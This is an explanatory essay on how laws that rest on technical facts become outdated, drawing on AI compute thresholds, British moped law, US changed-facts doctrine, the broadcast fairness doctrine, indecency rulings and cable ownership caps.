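# How AI rules built on present technical facts age as the technology moves

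## How technical facts enter rules and stop being true

Many government rules for artificial intelligence depend on a current technical fact, such as how much computation a powerful model needs, how developers build models, or what models can do. A factual claim about a technology on which a rule depends is called a technical premise. Lawmakers have also built technical premises into rules about railways, radio and motorcycles, and a rule often stays in force long after its premise has stopped being true.

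In AI, the premise is often about computation. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number the model uses afterward, when it answers or acts. A frontier model is one of the most capable, or most expensively trained, models of its time. The frontier therefore moves over time, while a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, stays the same until someone changes it.

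### Where the premise sits

British moped law is a simple example. Until 1971, a 16-year-old in Britain could ride a motorcycle of up to 250cc on learner plates. Hoping to reduce casualties among young people, the government then restricted riders of that age to mopeds, which had pedals and an engine of no more than 50cc. According to *Four fast fifties classic 1970s sports mopeds*, an account by the motorcycle dealer Fowlers, the government expected beginners to end up on sedate machines like the Raleigh Runabout.

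A technical premise can sit in three places in a rule like this. The first is the justification, the reason the rule is necessary or lawful, which here is that inexperienced riders come to harm on powerful machines. The second is the trigger, the test that decides whom or what the rule covers, which in 1971 was 50cc and pedals. Engine size was a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. The premise was that a small engine with pedals meant a slow machine.

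The premise can also lie in the means, which is what the rule requires people to do or use. British ministers chose to regulate how mopeds were built rather than how they were ridden. Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, shows that when an MP asked for a 40 mph speed limit for mopeds, the minister answered that it "would be difficult to enforce" and that a maximum designed speed in the legal definition was under consideration. That choice rests on the facts that police cannot easily enforce a separate speed limit for one class of vehicle, and that a machine keeps the top speed its maker gave it. The first would stop being true if automatic speed detection became cheap, and the second if owners could easily retune their engines.

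These parts of a rule can fail separately. In 1975 the same minister called casualty rates among young riders "high and rising", so the justification still held even though the trigger was already failing. Showing that a threshold is out of date therefore does not prove that the rule is unnecessary.

### Four ways of ageing

Sometimes only the number in a rule becomes outdated, while the measure still works. *Statutory Anachronism as a Constitutional Doctrine* (Divine, 2015) gives the example of American wrongful-death statutes with fixed payouts, which inflation has made nearly meaningless. Dollars still measure compensation well, so a larger figure would fix the law. Similarly, a lower engine-size limit would have fixed the British moped law if every manufacturer had gained the same extra speed per cubic centimetre.

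The result was worse in Britain, because engine size stopped indicating how fast a moped could go. Makers tuned 50cc engines for performance and put them in machines that were, in the words of Classic Mechanics' *Buying Guide* to the Yamaha FS1-E, "nominally fitted with pedals". The FS1-E was a small European-market motorcycle to which Yamaha added pedals for Britain. By 1977 many mopeds on the road could reach 50 mph, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1977). A lower engine limit would have barred slow machines along with fast ones, so ministers limited design speed instead. The new definition dropped the pedal requirement and excluded any machine first used on or after 1 August 1977 if its design speed exceeded 30 mph.

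A category in a rule can also stop applying when the thing it names no longer comes in the form the wording assumes. An electric motor has no cylinders, so it has no engine capacity to measure in cubic centimetres. The British government's current guide, *Driving licence categories*, applies the 50cc limit only to machines with an internal combustion engine and relies on design speed for the rest. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of how technical change unsettles law, describes a similar problem in American rules of evidence. A business record could stand in for its author's testimony only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computer systems constantly update their records and discard earlier versions, so there was no original to produce, and many courts had to change the rule.

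Finally, the need for a rule can disappear. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife, and was not impotent, was the father of her child. Bennett Moses reads it as a way to avoid speculation when paternity was hard to establish. Blood tests removed much of that difficulty, and in 1980 California changed the rule to allow them as evidence. Someone might still defend a limit on paternity testing, for instance to protect children, but that would be a new justification and need its own argument. The scarcity of radio frequencies, which once supported American limits on broadcasters' speech, raises the same issue on a larger scale.

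An outdated trigger can cover too much, too little, or both. Bennett Moses illustrates this with a common example from legal philosophy, the rule "no vehicles in the park". The rule would ban an imaginary "bubble car" that is silent and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it might not ban a noisy "hover car" that passes over the lawn without touching it. The 1971 definition of a moped had both faults. It let 16-year-olds ride at 50 mph, but kept them off any slow machine that had a 60cc engine or lacked pedals.

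A premise that became false is a different problem from one that was never true. The belief that 50cc meant slow fairly described the machines ministers had in mind, but became false after the law gave makers a reason to build faster ones. If the roads of 1971 had already been full of 50 mph mopeds, the government's evidence would have been at fault, and better fact-finding at the start would have fixed the problem. Nobody chooses the poor fit that technical change brings later, but Bennett Moses adds that a poor fit at the outset is usually deliberate, because lawmakers accept it for the sake of clarity, speed or compromise.

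### Why lawmakers still choose technical triggers

Parliament could have enacted its goal directly by forbidding 16-year-olds to ride "dangerously fast machines", but every case would then have needed an argument about what that meant. An engine limit is certain, so a maker knows before production starts whether a model complies. The limit is also easy to check, and a rider with a 125cc engine has little to argue about. Bennett Moses points out more generally that people comply more readily with rules that take little expertise to interpret, and that those who judge disputes can apply such rules from the text. The same certainty helps anyone who wants to get round the rule, as it helped Yamaha, which could see exactly what the wording required.

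Vaguer wording ages too. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general legal principles, since precise rules soon go out of date. One of Dickinson's main examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into government systems and extended in 1996 to practically any machine on the internet. Once computers were common at work, the offence of "exceeding authorized access" could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. Federal courts disagreed about this for years, until the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

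The history is a good warning about relying on premises that may stop being true, in this case that computers were rare and sensitive. It is weaker support for Dickinson's preference for broad standards over precise rules, because the phrase that caused the trouble contained no number and named no technique, and Congress itself widened the act. Technology-neutral drafting, which states a rule in terms of conduct or effects, avoids some kinds of ageing but not others.

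### Changed facts in court

American constitutional law has a rule for laws whose factual basis has disappeared, and it comes from a dispute over rent control. In 1919, when Washington was crowded after the First World War, Congress set up a commission with power to fix rents there. The law was due to expire after two years, but Congress extended it in 1921 and again in 1922, when it declared that the housing emergency still existed. The commission then cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the building's new owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

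In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may examine whether the facts that justified a law still hold. Justice Holmes wrote that a law that depends on a certain state of facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change", even if it was valid when Congress passed it. He said courts should respect a legislature's statement about present facts but need not ignore "an obvious mistake". A statement about the future "can be no more than prophecy", and events may refute it. By 1924 the government needed far fewer employees in Washington, and on the facts the justices already knew, they would have had to find that the law had ceased to operate. But the rent order dated from 1922, so they sent the case back for a lower court to establish the conditions at that time.

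Fourteen years later, in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the same Court repeated the rule but made it very hard to use. Congress had banned interstate shipment of "filled milk", skimmed milk with non-milk fat added to resemble real milk, because it considered the product unhealthy and an aid to fraud. A company that sold skimmed milk with coconut oil challenged the ban. The Court accepted that a challenger may show that the facts behind a statute "have ceased to exist", but it limited the inquiry to whether "any state of facts either known or which could reasonably be assumed" supports the law. If the point is at least debatable, the legislature decides it.

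Courts seldom apply the rule, mainly because disproving the original premise is not enough. The challenger must also disprove every other premise that a reasonable legislator might have held. The Court made the test for economic regulation even more lenient in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). *Changed Circumstances and Judicial Review* (Ponomarenko, 2014) points out that much also depends on which constitutional test governs the case. If the test requires a certain fit between a law's means and its ends, a court must at least consider whether circumstances have changed. If the test concerns only whether the legislature had a forbidden motive, the court should generally look at the facts as they stood when the law took effect.

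The filled-milk company eventually won. By 1972 its product, Milnot, blended skimmed milk and soya oil with added vitamins, and nobody disputed that it was wholesome. Food makers had meanwhile brought out imitation milks that fell outside the statutory definition, some of them also made from skimmed milk and vegetable oil. At least six looked almost identical to milk or evaporated milk and were shipped freely across state lines. In *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), the United States District Court for the Southern District of Illinois found that the danger of confusion had long since passed and that applying the ban to Milnot denied the company due process. The victory depended on unusual facts, because the two sides agreed on everything material and the judge could compare nearly identical products that the law treated in opposite ways. The judge also remarked that the dangers of cholesterol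 in animal fat were almost unknown when Congress passed the act, which suggests that part of the health case against filled milk may have been weak from the start.

The best-known modern use of the rule, *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), did not involve technology. It concerned a formula in the Voting Rights Act that determined which places needed federal approval before changing their voting laws. Congress renewed the act in 2006 without revising the formula. The Supreme Court voiced serious doubts in 2009, but Congress did not act, and in 2013 the Court struck down the formula, which rested on data some 40 years old. In *Do Laws Have a Constitutional Shelf Life?*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, Divine reads the case as turning on more than the formula's age. On this reading, the justices considered the approval requirement constitutionally suspect from the start because it treated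 states unequally and intruded on their powers, so only exceptional conditions could justify it. Divine reports that litigants including marijuana enthusiasts and funeral-home directors have since invoked the decision against other laws.

In the United States, courts would probably treat outdated AI rules differently depending on what they regulate. An outdated compute threshold in a law about ordinary commerce would likely survive a challenge, because a judge could imagine some reason for it. A rule that restricts speech must fit its purpose more closely, so it is more likely to be struck down when the facts change.

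Some lawyers would give judges more power over outdated statutes. Guido Calabresi, a Yale professor who later became a federal judge, proposed in 1982 that courts treat such statutes much as they treat their own precedents, or at least push legislatures to reconsider them. He reasoned that a statute is harder to revise than to pass. The obvious objection is that judges would be doing a legislature's work, and Divine cites the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel's warning that judges tend to disregard the limits of a doctrine when a serious case arises. Courts never adopted the proposal for statutes generally.

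Most of the work of fixing outdated rules therefore falls to the people who write them, and they have three main ways to do it. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Periodic review requires someone to re-examine a rule at set intervals while it stays in force. Delegated updating lets an agency or the executive change part of a rule under a power granted by the legislature, as British ministers did when they redefined the moped.

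## Broadcast scarcity and the fairness doctrine

For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required radio and television stations to air opposing views on public issues, although the government could not lawfully demand the same of newspapers. The legal justification for this rule, called the fairness doctrine, was the technical premise that there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987, but the Supreme Court decision that upheld it still stands, and the government still relies on that decision for other controls over what broadcasters air.

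### How scarcity became a reason to regulate speech

The premise fairly described American radio in the 1920s. A 1912 law required every station to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but the Secretary could not refuse one to a qualified applicant. This caused little trouble until the first standard broadcast stations opened in 1921. By November 1925, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), nearly 600 stations occupied all 96 broadcast channels and another 175 applicants were waiting. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours either. Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, using whatever frequencies they liked. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the 1943 opinion that with so many stations broadcasting, "nobody could be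 heard."

Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up a commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congressman White, a sponsor of the bill, said a recent radio conference had accepted that the number of stations must be limited "in the present state of scientific development". Even supporters of the law therefore described the shortage as a limit of current equipment, which could change.

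The 1943 case was about business contracts, not the coverage of opposing views. At the end of 1938, stations affiliated with the national networks used more than 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power, and many of their contracts barred them from carrying another network's programmes. When the Mutual network won exclusive rights to baseball's World Series in 1939, NBC and CBS invoked these clauses, and thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC decided to refuse licences to stations with such contracts, and the networks sued.

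Frankfurter upheld the rules because there was "a fixed natural limitation" on how many stations could operate without interfering with one another. He dealt with freedom of speech in one paragraph, reasoning that radio cannot be available to everyone, so the government must turn some people away and does not violate their rights by doing so. He also rejected the networks' view of the FCC as a traffic officer that merely kept signals apart. He wrote that Congress had given it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic".

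That reasoning went well beyond network contracts. The National Association of Broadcasters warned in its *NAB 1943 Special Legislative Bulletins* (1943) that the Court had handed a government agency "complete control of radio broadcasting". This was an exaggeration, but the Court had described a broader power than the case required. Frankfurter expected the FCC to act if "time and changing circumstances" showed that the rules no longer served the public interest.

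The case that tested the fairness doctrine itself began on 27 November 1964, when WGCB, a radio station in Pennsylvania, broadcast a 15-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he paid.

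By then the doctrine required stations to give public issues adequate coverage and to present opposing views fairly, at their own expense if they could not find a sponsor. In 1967 the FCC added written rules for two situations. A station that aired an attack on someone's character had a week to notify that person, supply a script or tape, and offer time to reply. A station that endorsed or opposed a candidate in an editorial had 24 hours to make a similar offer to the candidate it opposed or the rivals of the one it endorsed.

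The order and the rules both survived in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White's argument ran as follows:

1. Radio signals travel so far that they interfere with one another, so only a tiny fraction of the people who might want to broadcast can do so at the same time.
2. The government must therefore license some applicants and refuse others. If 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, 90 must go without.
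3. Nobody has a constitutional right to a licence, so those who hold one "stand no better than those to whom licenses are refused".
4. The government may therefore make a licensee share the frequency, or act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the community. It could have divided each broadcast day among several applicants, and a right of reply is a milder form of sharing.
5. The First Amendment's purpose is to give the public access to ideas, so the rights of viewers and listeners outweigh those of broadcasters.

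Only the claims about interference and the number of frequencies are technical, but the constitutional argument depends on them because a licensee owes nothing to rejected applicants if there is room for everyone.

The broadcasters argued that the shortage was already over, a challenge that the changed-facts rule allows. White replied that scarcity was "not entirely a thing of the past". Engineers had learned to use the spectrum more efficiently, but aircraft, police forces and five million citizens' band transmitters were using more of it. He also printed an FCC table from August 1968, which showed a shortage in the biggest cities but often room for another station elsewhere. In the ten largest television markets, stations or applicants had taken all 40 commercial channels in the older VHF band and 44 of the 45 in the newer UHF band. Across the 100 largest markets, 84 of the 297 commercial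 UHF channels were still available.

White answered that an empty channel did not put a newcomer on equal terms. Existing stations had experience, loyal audiences and network ties, partly because the government had chosen them first. He left open whether the doctrine could survive on other grounds if frequencies became plentiful, for instance because a local market could support only a few stations. The broadcasters also warned that stations would avoid controversy rather than give away airtime. White called this "speculative" and said the Court could reconsider if experience proved them right.

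### The same duty for newspapers

Five years later the U.S. Supreme Court considered a very similar duty in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*. A Florida law required any newspaper that criticised a candidate's record or character to print the candidate's reply free of charge, with equal space and prominence. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, who was running for the state legislature, and refused to print his reply.

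The justices unanimously struck down the law. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a responsible press is desirable but "is not mandated by the Constitution", and that editors decide what goes into a newspaper. Supporters of the law pointed out that many cities no longer had competing newspapers, but this did not persuade the Court. The opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. A city could therefore have one daily newspaper and a dozen radio stations, and only the stations had to offer a right of reply. The physical shortage of frequencies was now the main legal reason for treating broadcasters and newspapers differently.

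### The end of the doctrine

The U.S. Supreme Court first openly expressed doubt about the scarcity argument in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), which struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants. In footnote 11, the justices acknowledged growing criticism of the argument but said they would not reconsider it without "some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had advanced far enough to require a change.

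The FCC reviewed the fairness doctrine in a 1985 report. It said it had based the doctrine on three factors, the first of which was the limited supply of frequencies, which made each licensee a public fiduciary. After examining the growth of broadcasting and of newer outlets such as cable, it concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest and that it led stations to avoid controversial subjects. But the FCC kept enforcing the doctrine for the time being, partly because Congress may have written it into the Communications Act in 1959.

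In 1986, a federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had not written the fairness doctrine into law, which left the Federal Communications Commission free to drop it. The case concerned whether the doctrine covered teletext, which a U.S. Department of Justice brief described as text and graphics that stations sent in an unused part of the television signal. The judges also observed that broadcast frequencies were much less scarce than in 1943, and that many markets had far more stations than newspapers.

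In June 1987 Congress passed a bill to keep the doctrine by writing it into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. The Supreme Court had asked for a signal from Congress or the FCC, and Congress and the FCC had now sent opposite signals.

In August 1987 the FCC ended the doctrine in *Syracuse Peace Council*. The council, an anti-nuclear group, had complained that a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements in favour of a nuclear power plant without airing the other side. The FCC first ruled against the station, but reversed itself after an appeals court told it to consider the station's constitutional objection. The FCC said it no longer believed there was "scarcity in the number of broadcast outlets", and that the reasoning in *Red Lion* no longer justified weaker protection for broadcasters' speech.

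The appeals court upheld this decision in 1989 as a reasonable policy judgment, without deciding whether the doctrine was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990, so it never ruled on the FCC's response to its 1984 request for a signal.

The rules on personal attacks and political editorials stayed in force after the FCC ended the rest of the doctrine. They lasted until 2000, when the appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal them because it had failed to justify keeping them. The text of the doctrine remained in the federal regulations until 2011, when the FCC deleted it along with other obsolete media rules. The FCC ended the doctrine 19 years after the 1968 table showed vacant UHF channels, dropped the two related rules after 32 years and removed the text after 43.

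Those intervals are only rough, because scarcity had no clear end date. The number of full-power radio and television stations rose from 7,411 in 1969 to 15,273 at the end of 2004, according to a paper by an FCC lawyer giving a personal view (Berresford 2005, *The Scarcity Rationale for Regulating Traditional Broadcasting*). Cable grew faster, with the average system in Kansas City offering 22 channels in 1980 and 42 in 2000.

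Trouillard (2024), in *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector*, describes the FCC's 1987 decision to end the fairness doctrine as a policy choice that followed a broad push to deregulate broadcasting, and the record supports that reading. The number of stations had been growing for decades, yet the FCC reviewed the doctrine in 1974 and kept it. The doctrine ended only when the FCC's leaders wanted to end it, and they did so over the objections of Congress.

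### Whether the premise was ever true

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the scarcity argument in a 1959 article, ten years before *Red Lion*. He pointed out that almost every resource is scarce, in that people want more of it than exists. Land, labour and capital are all scarce, and the American economy usually lets prices decide who gets them. Scarcity alone therefore could not explain why the government should choose broadcasters, let alone supervise what they said. According to *The Overly Active Corpse of Red Lion* (Hazlett, Oh and Clark, 2010), the article did not influence the justices.

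The government had also created much of the shortage. The FCC gave new licences away, and as Berresford notes, anyone who gives away something valuable can expect more takers than supply. The VHF band could also have carried six or seven television channels with nationwide coverage, but the FCC preferred local stations, and its plan gave most communities fewer channels. Meanwhile it had FM radio and UHF television licences that nobody wanted for decades.

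Some of Berresford's other arguments are weaker. One is that the spectrum is not a physical thing, and that a telephone call moves electrons just as a broadcast does, yet nobody thinks the government should license telephone conversations. But two nearby stations on the same frequency drown each other out, unlike calls on separate wires.

Trouillard makes a more useful distinction between interference and scarcity. Two people who try to sit in the same spot on a bench get in each other's way even if the park is full of empty benches. Likewise, radio would need rules against interference even if frequencies were unlimited, but those rules could be purely technical. On this view, the chaos of 1926 came from stations using the same frequencies, not from a lack of them. As history, this goes too far, because stations already occupied every broadcast channel in 1925 and 175 applicants were waiting.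 With the equipment of the time and the band then set aside for broadcasting, there were too few channels for everyone who wanted one for free.

The weaker premise was that officials had to choose among applicants by judging the service they would provide. In 1943 Frankfurter had asked how else the FCC could decide between two equally qualified applicants. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes content rules for broadcasters, gives two answers, auctions and lotteries, in its 2026 filing *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements*. The FCC had already used both by then, and neither involves judging what an applicant will say. Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, and the FCC began them in 1994, 51 years after Frankfurter's question.

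The scarcity argument had two faults. It relied on a shortage of frequencies that was real at first but eased with new technology. It also assumed that the government had to compare applicants' programmes to assign licences. This was never a technical fact, because the government could have assigned licences by price or by lot from the beginning. Better economics could have exposed this second fault in 1927.

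### The best case for a duty to air opposing views

The doctrine is easier to defend if the argument starts from the licence, and Trouillard argues that the Court's reasoning actually started there. On this reading, law created the scarcity of broadcast channels, and the government gave a few companies valuable exclusive rights, so it could attach public duties to those rights. The number of frequencies in use then matters much less. *Red Lion* contains some support for this reading, particularly where White says that established stations owe their advantages to "a preferred position conferred by the Government".

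Trouillard's argument is more convincing as a replacement for the Court's reasoning than as a description of it. White wrote that the government may restrain licensees "because of the scarcity of radio frequencies", and he repeated the point in the sentence announcing the result. He also expressly declined to decide whether the doctrine could stand without a technological shortage.

A broadcast licence differs from a printing press because the government will punish anyone who uses the licensee's frequency without permission, whereas a newspaper's owner cannot have a rival arrested for printing another newspaper. The licensee's ability to speak depends on the government keeping others off the frequency, even if the licence was sold at auction. A reply rule gives a little of that exclusive time back to the public, while still letting the station broadcast whatever it likes first.

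One objection to the licence argument is that the government cannot usually make people give up free speech in return for a benefit. ITIF compares broadcast licences with trademarks. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court refused to let the government deny registration to disparaging trademarks, although registration is a benefit only the government can give. The comparison is imperfect because the registration rule penalised particular views, while the fairness doctrine on its face applied to all of them. The licence argument also has no obvious limit. Trouillard would extend it to internet platforms, arguing that they too depend on legal privileges, including immunity for what their users post.

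The practical objection is that a duty to air replies discourages stations from covering controversial subjects. The main evidence comes from the radio market after 1987. A study by Hazlett and Sosa, which Berresford cites, found that news, talk and other informational formats rose from about 7% of AM stations in 1987 to almost 28% in 1995. That fits the view that the doctrine had discouraged such programmes. But Berresford notes that music was moving to FM in the 1980s and 1990s because it sounded better there, which left AM stations needing something else to broadcast. The end of the doctrine probably contributed to the growth of talk radio, but these figures don't measure how much.

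### What *Red Lion* still allows

Before the Court upheld the fairness doctrine, campaigners had already used it for purposes its drafters did not intend. Hazlett and colleagues, drawing on a 1976 book by the journalist Fred Friendly, recount that Cook's complaint against WGCB came out of an organised campaign to "harass and intimidate" right-wing broadcasters. The cost of answering complaints and giving away airtime gave small stations a good reason to drop controversial speakers. The justices did not know about the campaign when they called the danger to free speech speculative.

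By mid-2026 the Supreme Court had not overruled *Red Lion*. The decision has lasted partly because other rules came to depend on it. In a 2009 case about broadcast indecency, several advocacy groups told the Court that even questioning the decision could upset media ownership limits, duties to carry political content and much of American spectrum policy. Opponents of the scarcity argument think this is exaggerated, but it shows why a court might hesitate to discard an outdated premise even if few people still believe it.

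The decision returned to public debate in September 2025, after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative speaker and supporter of President Trump. The comedian Jimmy Kimmel used the killing to set up a joke about the president on his late-night ABC show. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, threatened regulatory action against broadcasters that aired the joke, and two companies that own many stations suspended the show. According to *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine*, an October 2025 essay by the law professor Richard Pierce in The Regulatory Review, one company had a controversial merger waiting for FCC approval and the other regularly makes acquisitions that need it. Both later put the show back on the air.

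Pierce overstates what the Court decided in *Red Lion* when arguing that, as long as it remains law, every president will have "near-complete power" over what broadcasters say. White wrote that it would raise "more serious First Amendment issues" if the FCC stopped a station from carrying a programme or let the official government view dominate the airwaves. A penalty for a joke would be hard to justify from a decision about a right of reply. But the two companies gave in before any court could consider the matter. The FCC's power to approve licences and mergers in the "public interest" was enough pressure, and Frankfurter upheld that same broad standard in 1943 because frequencies were few.

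Equal time, which was not at issue in the Kimmel affair, is a separate duty that has been in federal law since 1927. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime must give rival candidates for the same office an equal opportunity. The section does not require a station to put any candidate on the air, and it bars the station from censoring what a candidate says. Appearances in genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events do not count. Because equal time is in a statute, the FCC could not abolish it as it abolished the fairness doctrine.

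In 2026 the dispute was about which programmes qualify for the news exemption. ABC asked the FCC to declare that *The View*, its daytime talk show, is a genuine news interview programme. In May the FCC invited public comments on the request and on whether the equal-time law is constitutional. In its notice, the FCC described broadcast spectrum as a "valuable public resource" and said the rules stop stations from unfairly favouring one candidate over another. ITIF reports that the FCC has relied on the 1943 and 1969 decisions in its current efforts to regulate broadcast content.

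ITIF argues that the law should fail without the special treatment those decisions give to broadcasting. The duty depends on content because it applies only when a broadcast includes a candidate. Courts normally strike down such rules unless they are the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The duty may also reduce political coverage, because an election can have dozens of qualified candidates and a station that cannot offer time to all of them may invite none.

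Equal time is easier to defend than the fairness doctrine was, because it applies to a small class of speakers and nobody has to judge whether coverage of an issue was balanced. The exemption for news is harder to defend, because someone must decide whether a talk show qualifies. An agency whose leaders dislike a programme could use that decision to make political interviews burdensome for it, much as activists in the 1960s used complaints against right-wing radio.

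Congress kept the equal-time rule in 1959 because the shortage of frequencies limited the number of stations. That year it added the news exemptions that ABC now relies on, and a Senate committee wrote that it would have "no hesitation in removing completely" the rule if there were no such limit. *Red Lion* quotes that statement as evidence that Congress had confirmed that frequencies were scarce, but Congress set no date for checking whether they still were.

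## Broadcast indecency, cable and internet rulings

American courts have used other facts about broadcasting, besides scarcity, to justify limits on speech. In 1978 the Supreme Court let the FCC penalise indecent programmes because radio and television reached people, especially children, as no other medium did. Rules for cable and the internet have since raised similar questions, and new technology has sometimes weakened and sometimes strengthened the case for regulation.

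### Indecent broadcasts

At 2 p.m. on 30 October 1973, the New York radio station WBAI played a recording of "Filthy Words", a 12-minute monologue by the comedian George Carlin that repeated the same few swear words throughout. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in the casebook *American Constitutionalism* that a parent heard it while driving with a young child and complained to the FCC. The monologue was indecent but not obscene, which matters because the Constitution protects indecent speech between adults but not obscenity.

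In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to penalise the station. It reasoned that broadcasting had a "uniquely pervasive presence" in people's lives, followed them into the privacy of the home, and was "uniquely accessible to children". Calling broadcasting unique was also a claim about every other medium, so the premise could become false even if radio and television never changed.

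The Court refused to extend this reasoning to telephone, internet and cable. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), it struck down a federal ban on indecent "dial-a-porn" telephone messages, distinguishing a caller who has to dial a number from a child who hears a car radio by accident. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down the parts of the Communications Decency Act that made it a crime to send minors indecent messages over the internet or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), it struck down a law that confined sexually explicit cable channels to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

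Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), pointed out that in all three cases the Court had applied strict scrutiny, which demands the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. Broadcasters don't get this protection. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009) gives the hours of the ban on indecent broadcasts as 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The Court would not let Congress close those same hours to cable channels.

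The legal treatment of a programme therefore depends on how it reaches the viewer. An FCC commissioner said in 2001 that a station's video would probably receive more protection if people streamed it than if they watched it over the air. The distinction seems even odder for Wi-Fi, which also travels by radio. According to a commentary for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Wi-Fi signals are just as prone to interference as broadcasts, yet nobody would accept government control over the content of all wireless internet traffic.

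### Two chances to reconsider

The Supreme Court had a chance to revisit *Pacifica* after the FCC tightened its policy. In 2004 the FCC declared for the first time that a single swear word used as an exclamation could be indecent. It then found that Fox had broken the rules by broadcasting swearing at two awards shows, including one in 2002 where the singer Cher swore while accepting a prize.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the FCC had explained its change of policy well enough. They put off deciding whether the policy was constitutional, because the appeals court had not yet ruled on that.

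Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately to attack both *Pacifica* and *Red Lion*, the fairness doctrine case. He argued that the Court should never have based a constitutional standard on "a set of transitory facts", since the meaning of the Constitution does not change with technology. He also argued that those facts had in any case disappeared. Most viewers now received broadcast channels in a cable or satellite package, much of the same programming was on the internet, and parents could use a device called the V-chip to block programmes they did not want their children to watch.

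In his majority opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia drew the opposite conclusion from the same changes. The appeals court had said that children probably heard more bad language from other sources than they did in the 1970s, and that this weakened the case for strict broadcast rules. Scalia replied that coarser entertainment elsewhere could justify stricter rules for broadcasters, to give parents "a relatively safe haven for their children".

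This justification is new because it depends on broadcasting being cleaner than other media, whereas *Pacifica* depended on broadcasting being more intrusive. It is reasonable for a family that watches television through an antenna, but much weaker for a household with cable, where a child can leave the safe haven by changing the channel.

After the appeals court found the policy unconstitutionally vague, the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled in 2012. All eight justices who took part agreed that Fox and ABC had received no fair warning that brief swearing or nudity could break the rules, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that it was therefore "unnecessary" to decide whether the policy was constitutional, as the ABA Journal reported. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately that *Pacifica* "was wrong when it issued" and that "time, technological advances" and the FCC's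 own rulings were reasons to reconsider it.

The decision left the FCC free to change its policy and courts free to review it, according to IP Intelligence Report's *Supreme Court Invalidates FCC Indecency Rulings, Dodges Major First Amendment Question*. *Pacifica* survived, although a conservative and a liberal justice had both said its factual basis was gone. In 2025 courts still reviewed limits on broadcast content more leniently than limits on other media.

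### The cable bottleneck

Cable television rules rested on a different technical fact. In the early 1990s most cable customers received all their channels through one company's wire, which let that company decide what reached the home. Congress feared that cable companies would drop local broadcast stations, which compete with them for viewers and advertising. The Cable Act of 1992 therefore required cable systems to carry those stations, a duty known as must-carry.

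The Supreme Court considered must-carry twice, in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994 and 1997). It gave cable stronger speech protection than broadcasting, but found that must-carry did not depend on the content of programmes and so had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The justices asked for more evidence in 1994 and upheld the duty in 1997.

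The same act required the FCC to stop any cable company from becoming so large that it could "unfairly impede" the flow of programmes to viewers. In 1993 the FCC capped each company's share of subscribers at 30%. Congress had also told the FCC to make its rules reflect "the dynamic nature of the communications marketplace".

The cap came before the federal appeals court in Washington for a second time in the D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009). By then the FCC was calculating it as follows:

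1. A new channel needed about 19 million subscribers to survive, or roughly 20% of the 96 million people who subscribed to cable or satellite television.
2. A channel reached only about 27% of the subscribers of the companies that agreed to carry it, partly because companies placed many new channels in digital packages that fewer customers received.
3. The channel therefore needed access to companies that together served about 70% of the market (20% divided by 27%, with some rounding).
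4. If the largest company refused to carry the channel, the others had to add up to that 70%, so no company could have more than 30%.

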